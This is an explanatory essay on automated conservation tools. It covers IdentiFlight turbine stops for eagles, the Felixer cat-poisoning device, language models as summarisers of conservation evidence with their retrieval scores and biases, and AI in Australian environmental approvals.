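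Even the share of the stock being caught is unclear. According to the fishers' union in VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026), the quota keeps the harvest rate at 12 percent, which implies a stock of about 490,000 tonnes. Goodlede gives 5 to 7 percent, which implies 840,000 tonnes or more. The two figures may cover different parts of the stock, but a rule that allows a 10 percent harvest would permit very different catches depending on which stock estimate it used.

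The government set the northern cod quota for only one year, and it also decides the catch limit for the neighbouring stock south of Newfoundland. In November 2026, Fagan reported in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (2026) that this stock was at a record low, with no sign of recovery. VOCM's *Minister says it’s Unlikely South Coast Cod TAC Will Go Against the* (2026) reported that the fisheries minister, Joanne Thompson, thought the catch limit was unlikely to go against the science.

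## Devices that act on wild animals without a person's approval

Some conservation devices act automatically because nobody could approve each decision in time. IdentiFlight, a camera system from the American company Boulder Imaging, stops wind turbines to protect eagles. An eagle flying at 15 metres a second covers the last 150 metres to a turbine in ten seconds. The Felixer, an Australian device, sprays poison onto feral cats to protect the native animals they hunt. A cat walks past the device in one or two seconds.

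### How IdentiFlight stops a turbine

Wind turbines kill far fewer birds than cats, windows or cars do, according to *Wind Energy Interactions with Wildlife* (2025), a review by the Renewable Energy Wildlife Institute. Collisions may matter more for birds of prey, particularly golden eagles, which American law protects along with bald eagles. After a federal prosecution in 2013, Duke Energy reached a settlement and began investing in ways to reduce collisions, including four IdentiFlight towers, at its Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming.

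Each tower is seven to ten metres high and has a ring of eight fixed cameras and a stereo camera that can turn and tilt. When the fixed cameras pick up a moving object, the stereo camera swings towards it, estimates its distance and photographs it five times a second. One program compares features such as wingspan and colour with a table of known species, and a neural network compares the photographs with the images it trained on. Both give an identification with a confidence score.

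McClure, Martinson and Allison (2018), in *Automated monitoring for birds in flight*, tested the four towers against human observers in August and September 2016. Raptor biologists then judged the photographs of 1,162 birds that both the observers and the cameras had detected. IdentiFlight failed to recognise 6 percent of the eagles, and the observers 31 percent. But IdentiFlight also labelled 28 percent of the other birds as eagles, against 2 percent for the observers, and only a third of the birds it called eagles were eagles.

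The cameras also detected nearly 6,000 birds that the observers missed, mostly farther away. Nobody checked the photographs of those birds, so the error rates apply to birds close enough for a person to see.

The software uses two imaginary cylinders around each turbine to determine when to stop it. In Wyoming, their radii were 150 and 350 metres for most of the study period. The software ignores birds outside the larger cylinder. If a bird enters the smaller one and the confidence that it is an eagle is at least 90 percent, the software always orders the turbine to stop. When the bird is between the two cylinders, the software orders a stop only if the bird's speed and direction would bring it to the blades within a set time, which was 15 seconds by late 2019.

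*Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines* (Duerr, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Wyoming turbines could stop in as little as 20 seconds, while those at a Californian wind farm took about 60. An eagle flying at 15 metres a second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds and 900 metres in 60, close to the cameras' range of 1,000 metres. With a 15-second warning, even the Wyoming blades would still be slowing when an eagle flying straight at them arrived. The rule gives more protection to birds that circle or approach slowly.

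### A year of simulated stops in California

Duerr and colleagues ran IdentiFlight for a year at the Manzana wind farm in California without connecting it to the turbines. The system recorded every order it would have sent them, and raptor biologists checked the photographs. It recognised 77 percent of the eagle images, well below the 94 percent of eagles it recognised in Wyoming. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Californian one is a share of images, taken about once a second, and the Wyoming one is a share of birds.

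Of the 6,289 orders that the biologists could check, 850 were for eagles and 5,439 were for other birds, mainly ravens. The system gave an order only when its confidence was above 89 percent, so if that score were calibrated, at least 89 percent of the orders should have been for eagles, but only 14 percent were. The target was rare, like the forest cat in camera-trap images. Ravens are more than 140 times as common as golden eagles in the deserts of southern California.

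When the manufacturer added the neural network so that the system would confuse fewer ravens with eagles, the share of other birds mistaken for eagles fell by 11 percentage points, but the share of eagles missed rose by 21 points. An operator who counted only needless stops would have seen an improvement. Later changes left both error rates slightly above their starting levels, and the simple feature table alone had performed at least as well as the final combination.

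The needless stops would have cost little. All the orders totaled about 355 hours, or 0.2 percent of the year for the 21 turbines involved. An average stop lasted 3.6 minutes, during which a 1.5-megawatt turbine at full power generates 0.09 megawatt-hours, worth $4.50 at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour.

The benefit of a single stop is also small. Only 13 of the 850 orders for eagles involved birds that went on to enter the circle swept by the blades. If the blades would hit one in ten of those birds, a stop for an eagle prevents about 0.0015 deaths on average. If the operator values an eagle at $50,000, that is worth about $76, and stopping pays when the chance that the bird is an eagle exceeds 6 percent. At $10,000, the threshold is about 29 percent. The actual share is 14 percent, so the error rate is acceptable at the higher valuation and too high at the lower one. The calculation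 leaves out wear on the turbines, which would raise both thresholds.

### The dispute over Wyoming's eagles

In *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2021) compared eagle deaths at the Top of the World wind farm before and after Duke Energy installed IdentiFlight there. They allowed for changes that affected the wider area, such as a good year for prey, by also tracking deaths at a wind farm about 15 kilometres away that never had the system. Deaths fell by 63 percent at Top of the World and rose by 113 percent at the comparison site. If deaths would have risen just as much at Top of the World without IdentiFlight, the system cut them by 82 percent (the researchers gave a range of 75 to 89 percent).

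Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, recalculated the effect as a 50 percent reduction, with a range from an 89 percent reduction to a 159 percent increase. They objected that the study covered only one site with the system, compared four years before the change with a single year after it, and ignored how much deaths vary from year to year. The comparison site's rise depended heavily on the date chosen to separate "before" from "after", and they saw no reason to assume Top of the World would have had exactly the same rise. They also asked why the analysis left out 7 of 42 reported eagle deaths.

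In their reply, *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations, and disregards realities* (2023), McClure and colleagues explained that those seven carcasses did not meet the study's rules because they lay outside the search areas or were found by chance. They also pointed out that the recalculation ignored the comparison site, and found that including it restored support for the system. This omission is a serious weakness because, without the comparison site, the recalculation can't separate the system's effect from that of a bad year for eagles.

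The critics were right, though, that the original range was too narrow. McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022) had already accepted this in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*, after similar comments from colleagues. They dropped the year in which Duke Energy was installing the towers, added data from 2020, and compared 66 turbines of the same model at each site.

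| | Top of the World | Comparison site |
|---|---|---|
| Carcasses found, four years before | 18 | 7 |
| Carcasses found, about 16 months after | 2 | 4 |
| Estimated deaths per year, before | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Estimated deaths per year, after | 1.5 | 3.9 |

Deaths at the comparison site slightly more than doubled. If the same had happened at Top of the World, its turbines would have killed about 9.5 eagles a year instead of 4.5. The estimate of 1.5 deaths a year is about 84 percent lower than 9.5, close to the published reduction of 85 percent. The new range for the reduction is 12 to 100 percent.

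As the table shows, the estimated reduction depends heavily on the four carcasses at the comparison site. If searchers had found two there instead of four, the estimate would have been roughly two thirds. Searchers also visited that site less often in the second period, every 56 days instead of every 30, and stopped for three months in 2020 because of health and safety restrictions. The estimated chance of finding a carcass there fell from 92 to 74 percent, and it could have been as low as 40 percent.

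IdentiFlight probably reduced deaths in Wyoming. Top of the World was at least as deadly as the comparison site in each of the four years before the system was running, and safer only afterward. But the data fit both a small reduction and a nearly complete one.

### What a handful of deaths can show

Rare events make any safety device hard to evaluate. Suppose a wind farm kills four eagles a year on average and each death is independent of the others. The probability of *k* deaths in a period when the average is λ is:

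$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

With λ at 4, the chance of one death or none in a year is 9 percent even if nothing has changed. Analysts often accept that a device works only if chance alone would produce a count that low less than 5 percent of the time, so after one year the count would have to be zero. The table shows the test's statistical power, which is the probability that a working device passes it.

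| Years after installation | Deaths expected without a device | Highest count that passes | Chance of passing if the device halves deaths | Chance of passing if it prevents 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 14% | 55% |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 61% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 20 | 12 | 79% | Over 99% |

A device that halves deaths would fail a one-year test six times out of seven, so a failed test is weak evidence that a device doesn't work. Studies with low power also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only an unusually low death count passes. In this example, the device passes only in a year with no deaths, when it appears to have prevented all of them. Real studies have less power than the figures in the table, because researchers have to estimate the usual death rate and the share of carcasses that searchers miss.

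Turbines kill many more bats than eagles, so the evidence for protecting bats is better. REWI estimates that turbines typically kill about three bats a year per megawatt, or 600 a year at a wind farm the size of Top of the World. Operators can protect bats with a simple rule that keeps the blades almost still in light winds. Across many studies, raising the starting wind speed to five metres a second reduced bat deaths by 62 percent on average. At one site, systems that also use live bat recordings reduced deaths by nearly 75 percent, but they lost more electricity than a fixed threshold of 4.5 metres a second would have.

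In southern Spain, where birds of prey gather to cross to Africa, 20 wind farms selectively shut down their most dangerous turbines for 13 years. Deaths of griffon vultures fell by 92.8 percent and those of other soaring birds by 61.7 percent, according to REWI. REWI's figure of 50 to 85 percent for camera systems, however, comes from competing analyses of one Wyoming site, and REWI calls for research on other places and species.

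Operators' reports are weak evidence that automatic turbine stops prevent eagle deaths. RenewEconomy's *Wind farm bird protection continues to cut eagle deaths* quoted a manager of the Cattle Hill wind farm in Tasmania. He told a 2025 conference that the site had gone more than 18 months without an eagle death and was losing less than 1 percent of its output to stops. The website later added a correction. The wind farm's compliance report, published in November 2025, recorded that a turbine had killed a Tasmanian wedge-tailed eagle in October 2024, within the period he described. Even a true claim of this kind would prove little, because a site that averages one eagle death a year has a 22 percent chance of going 18 months without one by luck.

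A faster method is to test each step that must work for an eagle to survive: detecting the bird, recognising it, and stopping the blades in time. Eagles fly past turbines far more often than they hit them, so one season can supply thousands of observations. *A standardized protocol for assessing the performance of automatic detection systems* proposes a common way of testing these systems and notes that birds still die at wind farms that use them. Such tests can show that a system is too slow or misses too many birds, but even a good result doesn't show how many birds it saves.

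### How the Felixer picks out a cat

Feral cats are a major threat to Australian wildlife. They prefer live prey, which makes them hard to bait, but Australia has used poison baits on them for years. Eradicat, the first bait developed there for feral cats, was registered in 2015 for south-west Western Australia, and land managers elsewhere used it under research and minor-use permits, according to PestSmart (2023), an Australian pest-management information service.

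The Felixer sprays a measured dose of gel containing sodium fluoroacetate, a poison usually called 1080, onto the fur of a cat passing within four metres. The cat doesn't need to be hungry, because it swallows the poison when it grooms itself. *Dying to be clean*, which describes early trials of the idea in pens, argues that not using food as bait also protects other species, because fewer native animals pick up the poison.

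The device recognises a cat with laser rangefinders, which measure the distance to whatever reflects their light. Beams at several heights give a rough outline of a passing animal. A kangaroo blocks a high beam that would pass over a cat's back, and a low animal such as an echidna blocks a beam near the ground that would pass under a walking cat's belly. The time the animal takes to pass helps indicate its length and speed. The device sprays only if the pattern fits a cat or, in some uses, a fox.

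A fixed rule of this kind involves no machine learning. IdentiFlight uses a neural network but can at worst stop a turbine needlessly, while the much simpler Felixer can kill the wrong animal, so a device's sophistication is a poor guide to how closely people need to supervise it.

The Felixer also takes photographs, which people can use to check what it sprayed. An image classifier could use photographs to help the device avoid spraying other animals. Suppose the rangefinders would spray 80 percent of passing cats and 2 percent of passing quolls, which are cat-sized native predators, and the classifier would label 90 percent of the cats and 5 percent of the quolls as cats. If the device sprayed only when both agreed, it would hit 72 percent of the cats and 0.1 percent of the quolls. This assumes that the rangefinders and the classifier make unrelated mistakes, but a quoll walking side-on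 in heavy rain might fool both. The classifier might also do worse at unfamiliar sites, as camera-trap classifiers do.

### Trials and permits

The Felixer's non-lethal mode lets researchers measure its errors before any animal is poisoned. For *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (2022), Rickards, Read and colleagues ran Felixers without poison at nine field sites in Tasmania, one in New South Wales and two wildlife sanctuaries. They chose Tasmania because its devils and quolls overlap with cats in size, habitat and behaviour, which makes them the hardest native animals to tell apart from cats. The simulated stops at the Californian wind farm similarly let researchers measure IdentiFlight's errors.

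Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020), in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, placed 20 Felixers in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock in South Australia to test their effect on cat numbers. They wanted fewer than 5 percent of activations to involve animals other than cats, so that people could use the device near towns or threatened species. A summary from the science news service Scimex, *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats*, reports that the device was effective.

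The result may not apply to open country, where no fence stops new cats from replacing the dead ones. At one device for every 130 hectares, a reserve of 1,000 square kilometres would need about 770 Felixers. Feral Cat and Fox's *Feral cat management tool* recommends them for smaller places, such as peninsulas, watercourses, fence lines and rubbish tips, and describes research on larger areas as still under way.

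Moseby and colleagues also tracked how often the devices fired, to learn whether cats came to avoid them. But the devices can fire less often either because cats avoid them or because fewer cats remain, so researchers need a separate count of the surviving cats.

Results from longer use are more mixed. In *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, Pedler, Read and colleagues used up to nine devices in the Strzelecki Desert, partly to remove cats that had entered a fenced sanctuary. They judged the Felixer a safe tool when combined with other methods, and found that software upgrades and better placement improved its identification of animals. But the devices were expensive and broke down often, so staff had to make repeated visits to repair them.

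Peel-Harvey Catchment Council (2023), which ran its own trial in Western Australia, reports that the device was highly specific to cats and foxes in earlier trials in several regions. John Read, who co-authored the studies by Rickards, Moseby, Pedler and their colleagues, is an ecologist at Ecological Horizons, the company that developed the device. Developers commonly test their own devices, but a trial run entirely by people without that connection would be more persuasive.

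Australian regulators have treated the cartridges as a controlled poison. NSW EPA (2020), the environment regulator of New South Wales, issued an order for 1080 cartridges that defines each Felixer location as a "bait site" and refers to a permit from the national pesticides authority. Dempster reports in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that Victoria has since allowed the cartridges on specified public land. Senior land managers must first obtain a state permit. The permits restrict who may use the poison and where, but the machine triggers each spray without a person's approval.

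### Errors that people can undo

The two devices have opposite patterns of error costs.

| | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| IdentiFlight | A turbine stops for a raven and loses a few minutes of output | The blades may kill an eagle |
| Felixer | A native animal or a pet may die | A cat walks away and keeps hunting |

IdentiFlight should order a turbine to stop even when the bird is only possibly an eagle, because a needless stop lasts a few minutes and an eagle's death is permanent. The Felixer should not spray when the identification is doubtful, since a cat that escapes may pass again. If killing a quoll is 20 times as bad as letting a cat go, for example, the Felixer should spray only if the probability that the animal is a cat exceeds 20/21, or about 95 percent.

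Inside a fenced sanctuary, one cat might kill dozens of bettongs, small marsupials that survive in few other places. If letting the cat go also counts as 20 units of harm, the threshold drops to 50 percent. But almost every animal that passes the device is native, so reaching 50 percent takes strong evidence. So a setting chosen for a rubbish tip could be wrong for a sanctuary.

A Felixer that loses power stops killing. A camera failure in IdentiFlight is more dangerous, because the turbines keep turning unless someone has programmed them to stop. In California, failed gaskets left an oily film on the camera windows for part of the year, and the system missed its highest share of eagles during that period.

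People make the important decisions before an animal arrives. Wind-farm managers choose the size of the cylinders, the confidence threshold and the warning time. *Eagles enter rotor‐swept zones of wind turbines at rates that vary*, a 2021 paper on the Wyoming site, explains that managers can base these settings on how much risk they will accept. In August 2018, the settings there were changed to let eagles come closer before a turbine stopped. The same settings applied to every turbine in every season, although eagles entered the blades' path more often at some turbines than at others. Stricter settings at the most dangerous turbines could save more birds for the same lost output.

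For the Felixer, the equivalent decisions are where to put it, whether to load the poison and when it may fire. Restricting it to the night would spare animals that are active by day, but not quolls, which also hunt at night. Managers can then check the photographs and move or switch off a device that sprays the wrong species, which protects later animals but not the one already sprayed. With IdentiFlight, a person could cancel a needless stop within seconds. People are better suited to this than to approving stops in advance, because they are better than the cameras at recognising birds that aren't eagles.

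### Objections to automated killing

Some people object to the poison because a cat sprayed with 1080 doesn't die at once and can suffer convulsions first. It dies after it has left, so nobody can end its suffering, and if it was nursing kittens, they may starve. This objection applies to 1080 however people deliver it. Automation doesn't limit land managers to 1080, since another cat bait, Curiosity, contains a different poison called PAPP.

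Other objections are to using a machine to kill. A ranger who shoots a cat has looked at that animal and taken responsibility for its death, whereas a Felixer kills without anyone judging whether that particular animal should die. If it kills a pet, the manufacturer, the land manager and whoever approved the permit share the blame. Because the device works day and night, it is also easy to keep killing out of habit, long after anyone last checked whether this still helps the native species.

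Supporters can reply that baits and traps already kill without a person choosing each animal. A bait on the ground poisons whatever eats it and leaves no record of what that was. The Felixer checks the animal's shape first and takes photographs that others can review. If it replaces baiting, it should kill fewer native animals and make mistakes easier to find. Doing nothing also harms native animals, because cats go on killing bettongs, bilbies and quolls.

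The argument that Felixers are more selective than poison baits is convincing for people who already accept baiting, provided that Felixers replace baits instead of adding to them. It doesn't address objections to all poisoning, and it compares the device with the least selective alternative. Cage traps take more labour and many cats avoid them, but the ranger who checks a trap can release a quoll unharmed or take a lost pet home.

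## Chatbots and language models as advisers on conservation evidence

Turbines and poison sprayers have to act within seconds, but many conservation decisions leave time to ask for advice. Before buying two hundred nest boxes, the manager of a wood might want to know whether they have helped a declining bird elsewhere. People who make such decisions increasingly ask a language model. Because the model doesn't act on its own, its mistakes do harm only if the manager believes them.

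### What the answer should rest on

Studies can easily give a wrong idea of whether nest boxes work. Birds may move into the boxes from natural tree holes, so counting occupied boxes doesn't show that the population has grown. A better study puts boxes in only some woods and counts breeding pairs in all the woods before and after.

The Conservation Evidence project at the University of Cambridge collects tests of this kind. Its staff summarise the studies and group them by action, and experts rate how likely each action is to help or harm, taking into account how certain the evidence is. When Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) described the database in *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, it listed 3,890 actions and more than 8,800 studies. Only 2,250 of the actions had been studied, and the database had no tests of the other 42 percent.

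### Answering from memory and answering from documents

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text from the text so far. A plain chatbot answers from the patterns that training left in its weights. It may have been trained on Conservation Evidence's pages, which are free online, but it keeps no record of which study a sentence came from. It can also produce a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

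In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a chosen collection for documents that match the question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then answers from the documents, and the manager can check the answer against them. If the search returns the wrong pages, the model has to answer from those or from what it learned in training.

Iyer and colleagues compared three ways of searching. A keyword search ranks documents by how often they contain the words in the question, so a search for "nest boxes" could miss a page about "artificial nesting sites". An embedding search turns every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This search could find that page, but it might also return pages about bat boxes. The hybrid method takes the five best results from each search, and a second small model compares all ten with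 the question and keeps two.

### The exam

The team had one language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write multiple-choice questions from the database's summaries, each with four possible answers. After automatic filters removed faulty ones, 1,867 questions remained. Ten models from 2024 then took the exam under several conditions, including from memory, with two documents from each kind of search, and with the correct document supplied. These are the scores of four of them:

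| Model | From memory | With hybrid search | With the correct document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1, large version | 68.7% | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.4% | 83.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.1, small version | 62.6% | 80.1% | 90.4% |

The scores from memory are inflated, because a random guess among four answers is right a quarter of the time. If GPT-4o had recalled some answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have needed to recall about 60 percent of them to score 69.8 percent. A chatbot answering a manager's question has no list of four answers to choose from.

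Hybrid search found the correct document for 83.2 percent of the questions, compared with 75.2 percent for embeddings and 61.8 percent for keywords. With hybrid search, GPT-4o answered 90.2 percent of the questions correctly, so some correct answers came with the wrong document. GPT-4o scored 94.4 percent when given the correct document and an irrelevant one, and 69.8 percent from memory. If those rates applied when the search succeeded and when it failed, its total would be 0.832 × 94.4 + 0.168 × 69.8, or about 90 percent, and roughly one correct answer in eight would not have come from the document that should have supported it. Iyer and colleagues point out that the pages for related actions overlap, so a neighbouring page sometimes holds the answer.

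To compare the models with people, two researchers picked 45 clear questions, and six other members of the Conservation Evidence team answered them with the database open. These experts averaged 94.8 percent and typically took over two minutes a question. With hybrid search, the models scored between 86.7 and 97.8 percent, and only the small Llama model did significantly worse than the experts. Each question was worth 2.2 points, so GPT-4o's lead over the average expert was between one and two questions. Hybrid search also found the right page about as often as the experts did, 88.9 percent of the time against 87.8.

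The experts set a high standard because they had built the database, but the exam was otherwise easy. A language model wrote each question about a single action, using the page that contained the answer. The team also removed questions that asked only how effective an action was, because the database's ratings would have supplied the answers. The exam therefore tested whether models can find and read a summary. It hardly tested whether they can weigh strong studies against weak ones, which is what the manager with the nest boxes most needs.

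Iyer and colleagues conclude that a language model is good enough to direct visitors to the right page of the database. They warn against using an unmodified general chatbot for advice, because the models did much worse without the documents and because free-form answers leave more room for error than multiple-choice ones. All ten models are now old, and an eleventh, from the GPT-3.5 family, did notably worse than any of them. Current models would probably score higher, but they still can't cite a study they haven't looked up.

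### How one good score can hide a bad summary

Several of the same researchers have since tested free-form answers in a preprint led by Radhika Agrawal, Sadiq Jaffer and Alec Christie. Madhavapeddy (2026) describes the study in *Avoid being misled by single metrics when evaluating AI-driven evidence summaries*. The team gave four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2) 520 questions from conservation practitioners, along with tools for searching the database. The models decided what to look up, read it and wrote summaries, and the team scored about 24,000 statements from those summaries.

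The preprint proposes three measures. Coverage is the share of relevant evidence that the model found. Attribution measures whether the statements cite their sources accurately. Faithfulness measures whether those sources support the statements. A different model came first on each measure.

Gemini's statements were the most faithful to their sources, which supported more than 90 percent of them. But Gemini ran fewer than half as many searches as the others, read the fewest pages and found only about half of the relevant evidence, while the other three found 65 to 73 percent. For a question about the benefits and harms of prescribed fire in North American forests, Gemini's summary described the effects on amphibians accurately, with correct citations. It missed the evidence on mature and young trees, an omission a forester would not have found by checking the citations.

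This could mislead the manager with the nest boxes. Suppose the database holds ten relevant studies. Five compared woods with and without boxes and found no increase in birds, and the other five reported that birds used the boxes.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies found | 3 of 10 (30%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Statements with a correct citation | 6 of 6 (100%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
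| Statements that the source supports | 6 of 6 (100%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |

If the three studies in summary A all report birds using boxes, the manager will buy the boxes. Summary B has three unsupported statements, but it must include at least two of the studies that found no increase. A reader can catch B's errors by opening the sources, but can't tell from A that seven studies are missing.

An average over 520 summaries can also hide bad ones. Kimi K2 cited a source for nearly every statement in some summaries and for fewer than half in others. A manager who reads a single summary can't know in advance which kind it will be.

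Telling a model to be thorough may not be enough. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, a June 2026 preprint about machine-written text in general, reports that explicit requests for thoroughness did not close the gap in coverage. It recommends scoring coverage and faithfulness together, which requires a complete list of what a good answer should contain. A curated database can supply that list, but the open web can't.

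### Choosing and weighing studies

Finding papers on a topic is easier than deciding which ones are eligible for a review. *MetaSyn* (2026) tested both tasks using 442 published meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, and a library of 140,000 articles. The best search put 90.9 percent of the eligible studies among its top 200 results. But no complete system kept more than 52.7 percent of them in its final selection, because the models couldn't reliably separate eligible studies from others on the same topic that didn't meet the inclusion criteria. In the nest-box case, the criteria might exclude any study that didn't compare woods with boxes to woods without them.

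A system built for conservation did much better on a different test. *AI-assisted Living Evidence Databases for Conservation Science* reports that an automated pipeline found 97 percent of the studies included in an earlier large manual review, along with relevant ones the review had missed. People and the model can refine the inclusion rules together, which may help explain the better result, though the rules may also have been easier to apply. The 97 percent figure doesn't measure how many irrelevant papers the pipeline let through, and someone has to remove those.

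Interpreting evidence seems to be harder still for language models. Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026), in *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, split a review about the future of work into tasks and compared language models with experts on each. The models did worst at interpreting the evidence and at combining different kinds of source. In conservation, *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) similarly found that models were good at retrieving facts about species but unreliable where an assessment called for judgement, and that their results favoured charismatic vertebrates.

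A well-written summary can easily hide weak evidence. Suppose nine studies counted birds in nest boxes, and one small study compared woods with and without them. The sentence "Ten studies have tested nest boxes, and most report positive results" would be true, and a checker could trace it to its sources, but it gives a manager no reason to expect that nest boxes will increase bird numbers. Ammar and colleagues list persuasive but misleading summaries among the main risks of language models in ecology, because they obscure uncertainty and make it unclear who is responsible for the conclusion. A consultant may paste the sentence into a report or an approval document, whose readers are even less likely to look at the ten studies.

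### Whose experience chatbots draw on

Chatbots learn from available text, and much more of it comes from some places than from others. Mammides, Gu and colleagues warn in *Emerging Applications of Large Language Models in Ecology and Conservation Science* that biased training data can leave out minority voices. In an experiment they cite, researchers put 30 questions about ecological restoration to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, between June and November 2023. They asked each question 1,000 times because a chatbot's answers vary, and analysed all 30,000 answers.

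Two thirds of the restoration experience in ChatGPT's answers came from the United States, Europe, Canada or Australia. High-income countries came up 7.8 times as often as low- and lower-middle-income ones. Nearly a quarter of the 81 countries that have pledged to restore land never appeared. The missing countries included the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Central African Republic, which together plan to restore more than 16 million hectares by 2030. Indigenous and community groups made up 2 percent of the organisations ChatGPT mentioned. When the researchers checked 150 of the experts it had named, 57 had the wrong name or affiliation or didn't work on restoration.

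The answers also favoured restoration with trees, which accounted for almost 92 percent of the mentions of plant types. Savannas accounted for 0.3 percent of the mentions of ecosystems. Positive statements about restoration were 25 times as common as statements about its harms. Such advice could lead to bad decisions, since planting trees in a natural grassland can damage it. A June 2026 article on iAfrica makes the same point about chatbot advice and Africa's savannas.

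The comparison with pledges is harsh because a government can promise to restore millions of hectares before anyone there has published a study. Even a perfectly balanced summary of the literature would contain little about some of these countries. The advice is still no more useful to a manager in Tanzania, but part of the bias comes from the published record, and a better chatbot would not remove that part.

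Some of the same researchers also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, using 20 questions and 40,000 answers. GPT-4 named real experts considerably more often and mentioned 33 countries that GPT-3.5 had left out. The share of experts based in the United States fell from 73 percent with GPT-3.5 to 57 percent with GPT-4. But high- and upper-middle-income countries still made up at least 88 percent of country mentions for both models, so GPT-4 was more accurate but not much more balanced. The team collected the answers in the summer of 2023, so the study doesn't test current models.

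Outside conservation, newer models have done better on some tests of regional bias. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on 100 questions that gave no reason to prefer one region over another. GPT-3.5 scored 9.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.5, with lower scores indicating less bias. The restoration figures from 2023 may therefore overstate the bias in today's chatbots. Putting the same restoration questions to current models would test this.

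Adding search to a language model doesn't remove the problem of uneven coverage. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models with web search drew on less local and less diverse news than ordinary search engines did. Conservation Evidence has its own geographic, taxonomic and language gaps, as Iyer and colleagues acknowledge, and a system that searches it will repeat them. But such a system can state where each study took place, so a manager in Kenya could at least see if every test of an action came from Britain.

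### Invented papers in the evidence base

Retrieval depends on the documents being genuine. In a 2025 comment in *Nature*, a group including several Cambridge researchers warned of "poisoned literature", meaning fake papers and doctored data that language models make easy to produce. The University of Cambridge's *Will AI speed literature reviews or derail them entirely?* summarises their argument. Reviews already cite retracted papers, and most of those reviews remain uncorrected a year after their authors are notified.

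Fake references are the easiest part of the problem to count. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that Columbia University researchers checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 that were probably fake. That is about one in 24,000, but the rate rose twelvefold from 2023 through 2025. *Nature*'s news team, which looked at books and conference papers as well as journals, estimated in 2026 that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid AI-generated references.

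Fake studies in real journals do more damage than fake references, and they are harder to spot because a reader who looks them up will find them. For example, if five genuine studies found that nest boxes changed the number of breeding pairs by 2, 0, 4, −2 and 1 percent, the average would be 1 percent. Adding two invented studies that each report a 30 percent increase would raise it to about 9 percent. A language model that retrieved all seven and reported them correctly would score perfectly on coverage, attribution and faithfulness, because these measures compare the summary with the retrieved studies and don't test whether the studies are genuine.

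The *Nature* comment suggests that AI could also help detect fake papers. Evidence TAP's *What we're building* describes a Cambridge system that continually collects new research, assesses how each study was designed and links every output to its source. When a journal retracts a paper, staff with such a system can find every summary that used it. A plain chatbot trained on the paper provides no such list, and its developers can't easily remove what it learned.

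### Managers without time or journal access

People who don't ask a chatbot seldom read ten studies carefully instead. Buřivalová, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *An open‐contributions platform for evidence on forest conservation*, report that decision-makers often choose strategies without consulting all the relevant evidence, partly because it is behind paywalls and written in overly technical language. The Conservation Evidence experts needed over two minutes to answer a narrow question from a database they knew well. A warden who had never used the database and was asking about several actions would need far longer.

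Language models can also translate research. Mammides and colleagues note that journals often publish important ecological findings in local languages, and that language models generally translate better than earlier tools. Translation could bring a Spanish or Chinese study to a manager who would never have found it, and so reduce some of the geographic bias that the models otherwise repeat. Cost need not exclude poorer organisations, because the large Llama model, which anyone can download, scored within about two points of GPT-4o in the 2025 exam.

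The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation is becoming more evidence-based* (2026) argues that some organisations need help starting to use evidence, while others need tools that fit it into their routine work. The Cambridge group plans such a tool, a chat interface to its database. According to ai@cam's *Conservation Co-pilot*, the database has had more than a million users, and the challenge is to keep the interface from misrepresenting the science.

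A cautious chatbot would do only what the 2025 exam tested. A woodland manager would ask about nest boxes in ordinary words and get a link to the right page, where people have summarised the studies and rated the evidence. If the page listed no studies, the manager could test the boxes by putting them in half of the wood and counting the birds in both halves.

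## AI in environmental approvals: Australia and the United States

Australia's government is testing an AI tool to guide developers through questions such as whether a housing estate needs environmental approval. A laboratory in the United States is testing tools that search past environmental reviews and help to draft new ones. Bad advice about nest boxes may waste a woodland manager's money, but a wrong answer about approval can do more damage because the developer may then clear the land.

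### What an approval decides in Australia

Under Australia's Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act), a project needs federal approval if it is likely to have a significant impact on a matter of national importance. These matters include threatened species, migratory species and some water resources. At a Senate hearing on 25 May 2026 (*Proof Committee Hansard*, 2026), a senator asked whether a builder who cuts down 50 old gum trees has to plant 50 new ones. Officials replied that it depends on the trees. If no protected species needs them, the builder doesn't need federal approval. If a threatened cockatoo breeds in them, the builder has to avoid harming it where possible, reduce the remaining harm, and make up for the rest with an offset, such as improving habitat elsewhere.

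The company first judges whether its project might have a significant impact and, if so, refers it to the government. It must also supply up-to-date wildlife surveys. Officers assess the project, and the environment minister, or an official acting for the minister, approves or refuses it.

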